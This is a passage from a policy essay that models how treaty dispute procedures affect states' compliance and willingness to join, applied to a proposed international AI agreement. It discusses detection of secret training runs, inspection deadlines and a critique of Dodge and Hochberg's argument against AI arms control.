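The evidence from arms control points the same way but is weaker. *Signed but Not Sealed*, by Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, also from the Uppsala event, used the centre's full set of 128 agreements to study why states sign treaties and then fail to ratify them. It found no significant link between failure to ratify and the amount of verification, the presence of dispute procedures, or whether a treaty had two parties or many. The team suspects that domestic politics matters more. But a state that dislikes a dispute procedure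 may never sign, and a study of signed treaties that go unratified would miss this.

### A simple model of compliance and joining

The procedure that deters cheating best may be one that nobody wants to join. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers.

A party complies if its gain from cheating is no greater than the penalty it expects:

G ≤ p × r × S

G is the gain from cheating, p is the chance that others detect it, r is the chance that detection leads to a remedy, and S is the cost of the remedy to the cheat. The party joins if the agreement is still worth having after it allows for mistakes:

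B − C − w × S ≥ 0

B is the benefit of the agreement, C is the cost of opening up to inspectors, and w is the chance of wrongly suffering the remedy. Suppose G is 20, p is 0.5, S is 100, B is 15 and C is 5 in three designs that differ only in r and w.

| Design | r | w | Deterrence (p × r × S) | Value of joining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 8 | Joins, then cheats |
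| Automatic targeting | 0.9 | 0.15 | 45 | −5 | Would comply, but doesn't join |
| Independent fact-finding | 0.6 | 0.05 | 30 | 5 | Joins and complies |

Consensus rarely produces a remedy, so a member can expect to profit from cheating. Automatic targeting, in which a penalty takes effect against a chosen state unless someone blocks it, deters cheating but is too risky for the target. Independent fact-finding deters cheating without too much risk to the target, but only because of the numbers chosen. With these values for G, p, S, B and C, a design works if detection leads to a remedy at least 40 per cent of the time and the chance of a wrongful remedy is at most 10 per cent. Automatic targeting fails only the second condition, so adding a quick independent check before the penalty takes effect might be enough to fix it.

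The value of 8 for consensus is too high. If the other members face the same odds, they will cheat too, and an honest member won't get the full benefit of 15. If it expects a benefit of less than 7, it does better to stay out.

A side payment can make the target willing to join under automatic targeting. The target needs at least 5 to break even, and a payment of 10 raises its value of joining from −5 to 5. If a remedy would also stop the payment, the target has more to lose by cheating, so S rises to 110 and deterrence rises from 45 to 49.5. The value of joining falls to 3.5, because a wrongful remedy would stop the payment too. The annual oil deliveries to North Korea worked roughly like this.

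A complainant that faces no remedy has an r of zero, so it will break its promises for any gain. Its w is also zero, so joining is worth 10 to it. A sensible target would take this into account. If the target sees a one in three chance that the complainant will break the deal and leave it with no benefit, its expected benefit falls from 15 to 10 and its value of joining falls to −10. Any government offered a clause like snapback could reason this way after watching what happened to Iran.

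Negotiators could also change the size of the penalty, S. If they halve it to 50, automatic targeting still provides deterrence of 22.5, and joining is worth 2.5 even without a side payment. This is one reason to favour the limited penalties in the North American labour procedure. Doubling S to 200 would barely make consensus workable in theory, but members are less likely to agree on a harsh penalty, so r would probably fall.

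None of the three designs deters cheating when the gain from it is above 45. A government might value cheating at much more than that if it thought a secret training run would give it a lasting military lead.

### Hard cases attract harsh procedures

Comparing the two designs partly means comparing easy disputes with hard ones. The US–Soviet commissions dealt with two governments that, in the early years at least, both wanted their treaties to survive. The Security Council gave Iraq a target-specific procedure because Iraq had invaded its neighbour and could not be trusted to disarm. A symmetric commission would probably have done no better there, so the Iraq case does not show that target-specific procedures lead to war.

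Koremenos's 2007 study finds a similar pattern across many treaties. States include dispute clauses more often when the problem is hard, for instance when each side is tempted to cheat or can't predict the outcome. *The design of dispute settlement procedures in international agreements* cites this work for the view that governments include such clauses deliberately. If treaties with dispute clauses had more violations, the cause might therefore be the harder problems they address rather than the clauses.

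There is also a bias in the other direction. *Dispute resolution provisions* (2016), another chapter of Koremenos's book, describes an argument by the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that states join only agreements that already suit them. If so, good compliance is weak evidence that the procedure works, because members would have behaved the same way without it. This bias probably favors mild procedures most, since a state can join an agreement that has one without planning to change anything.

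Procedures from the 1990s may look effective partly because governments were getting on unusually well. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Weapons had not become less dangerous, so the change probably had more to do with relations between the great powers.

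Comparisons within a single dispute are more informative. Russia could block an investigation of Syria in the Security Council, but a few months later it could not block one at the OPCW. The accused state and its protector were the same, so the voting rule probably made the difference. This is good evidence that design affects whether anyone makes a finding, but not that it secures compliance.

The change from NAFTA to USMCA is close to a test of how dispute resolution design affects compliance, although Mexico's own labour reform at about the same time complicates the comparison. Some companies acted only after an American complaint, so the complaint procedure probably caused part of the improvement.

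Design still leaves a lot unexplained, since very similar commissions settled the problem of the RS-24 but not the 9M729 dispute.

### Deadlines and the speed of AI

Most of the procedures would outlast the 29-day training run on 10,000 chips in the earlier example.

| Procedure | Time allowed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection for chemical weapons | 12 hours' notice | Nobody has requested one |
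| Complaint under the 2025 draft AI treaty | Five days to explain and 24 hours to open a site, with no deadline for the Council's approval | Nobody has adopted the treaty |
| IAEA finding against North Korea | No deadline | 51 days from the request for a special inspection |
| Snapback against Iran | 65 days at the fastest | More than five years from the European complaint |
| USMCA labour case | About 145 days | 640 days at Camino Rojo |

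Even the fast procedures have less time than the table shows, because no state complains on the first day of a run. If state A notices the unusual cooling on day 15, a ten-day period for an explanation leaves only four days to inspect the site and stop the run. With 100,000 chips, the whole run would take less than three days, and a procedure that begins with a letter would almost certainly be too late.

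Leklem and Maheshwari suggest letting unusual chip use trigger an inspection automatically, without a government having to make an accusation. They argue that challenge inspections go unused when a great power protects the violator, so an automatic trigger would address political reluctance as well as delay. But unusual chip use is often innocent, and the agreement would have to specify whether a run stops while inspectors investigate. A short pause would harm an innocent company much less than a wrongful penalty after a finding, so a pause is easier to accept.

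Delay weakens deterrence unless the remedy can still reach the finished model or its developer. Suppose the violator has copied the model to other sites before the finding, so the remedy causes it a loss of 30 instead of 100. Deterrence under independent fact-finding drops from 30 to 9, well below the gain from cheating. Leklem and Maheshwari say that AI capabilities change in cycles of six to 24 months, so a case as slow as Camino Rojo could end with a ruling on a model that hardly anyone still uses.

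Slow rulings are better suited to questions that will come up again. A panel that took a year to decide how to add up linked training runs would be no help in the first case, but its ruling could prevent the same argument in the next one.

### Would equal rules bind the United States more than China?

The model so far assumes that both sides are equally likely to get caught. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) dispute this in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that American companies would mostly obey an AI agreement because American courts and agencies enforce treaties at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. They add that China is behind in AI and would benefit from slowing everyone else down. They also warn that a country that keeps its promises stops learning about the technology it has given up, while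 a country that cheats keeps learning.

Supporters of target-specific rules have a point about detection. A secret training run in the United States would have to stay hidden from journalists, Congress, courts and employees who can quit and talk, and China has fewer of these checks. Suppose the chance of detection is 0.8 in the United States and 0.3 in China. Under independent fact-finding, deterrence is then 48 for the United States but only 18 for China, just below the gain of 20 from cheating, so the same rules would deter the United States but not China.

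But in this example, inspections would only have to raise the chance of detection in China to one in three to make cheating unprofitable. Under consensus, even certain detection would only just be enough. The difference between the two countries is therefore a good argument against an agreement that relies on trust or lets the respondent block an inspection, but a weaker one against equal rules with strong inspections.

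Dodge and Hochberg's article says that such inspections are almost impossible, because AI depends on things like computing time and engineering talent that nobody can inspect or cap. This claim is in the middle section, which an accompanying note says was largely the work of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The same section recommends strict controls on chips, including those already in circulation, and on cloud access to them. If the United States can track chips well enough to keep them from China, inspectors should be able to count at least some of them in a data centre. The section also acknowledges that current controls leak, citing alleged chip smuggling through Singapore and Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. An agreement with imperfect inspections has to be compared with those controls, which are also imperfect.

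Not all of Dodge and Hochberg's historical examples support their argument. The Treaty of Versailles disarmed Germany but not the victors, so Germany's violations show what happens when nobody enforces one-sided rules. The Soviet examples, such as the Krasnoyarsk radar, are more relevant. The 9M729 missile is their best example, because the United States stayed in the INF Treaty for years after concluding that Russia was cheating.

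The claim that China gains because it is behind also depends largely on cheating. If both countries stopped at their current levels and complied, the American lead would remain. A limit above China's current level would let China catch up to that limit, to the disadvantage of the United States, but negotiators could foresee this and bargain over where to set the limit.

Chinese negotiators would have their own doubts about how firmly the rules bound Washington. The United States left the Iran deal while Iran was complying, and in 2019 President Trump announced that it would withdraw its signature from the Arms Trade Treaty, which it had never ratified, as Sánchez García and colleagues note. Dodge and Hochberg could fairly answer that openly leaving a treaty isn't the same as secretly breaking it, but the other side may suffer a similar loss either way, especially if it has already shut down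 data centres or shown inspectors its most sensitive sites.

If Dodge and Hochberg are right about how China would behave, the United States has more to gain than China from inspections that neither government can veto, but it would have to accept the same inspections at home.
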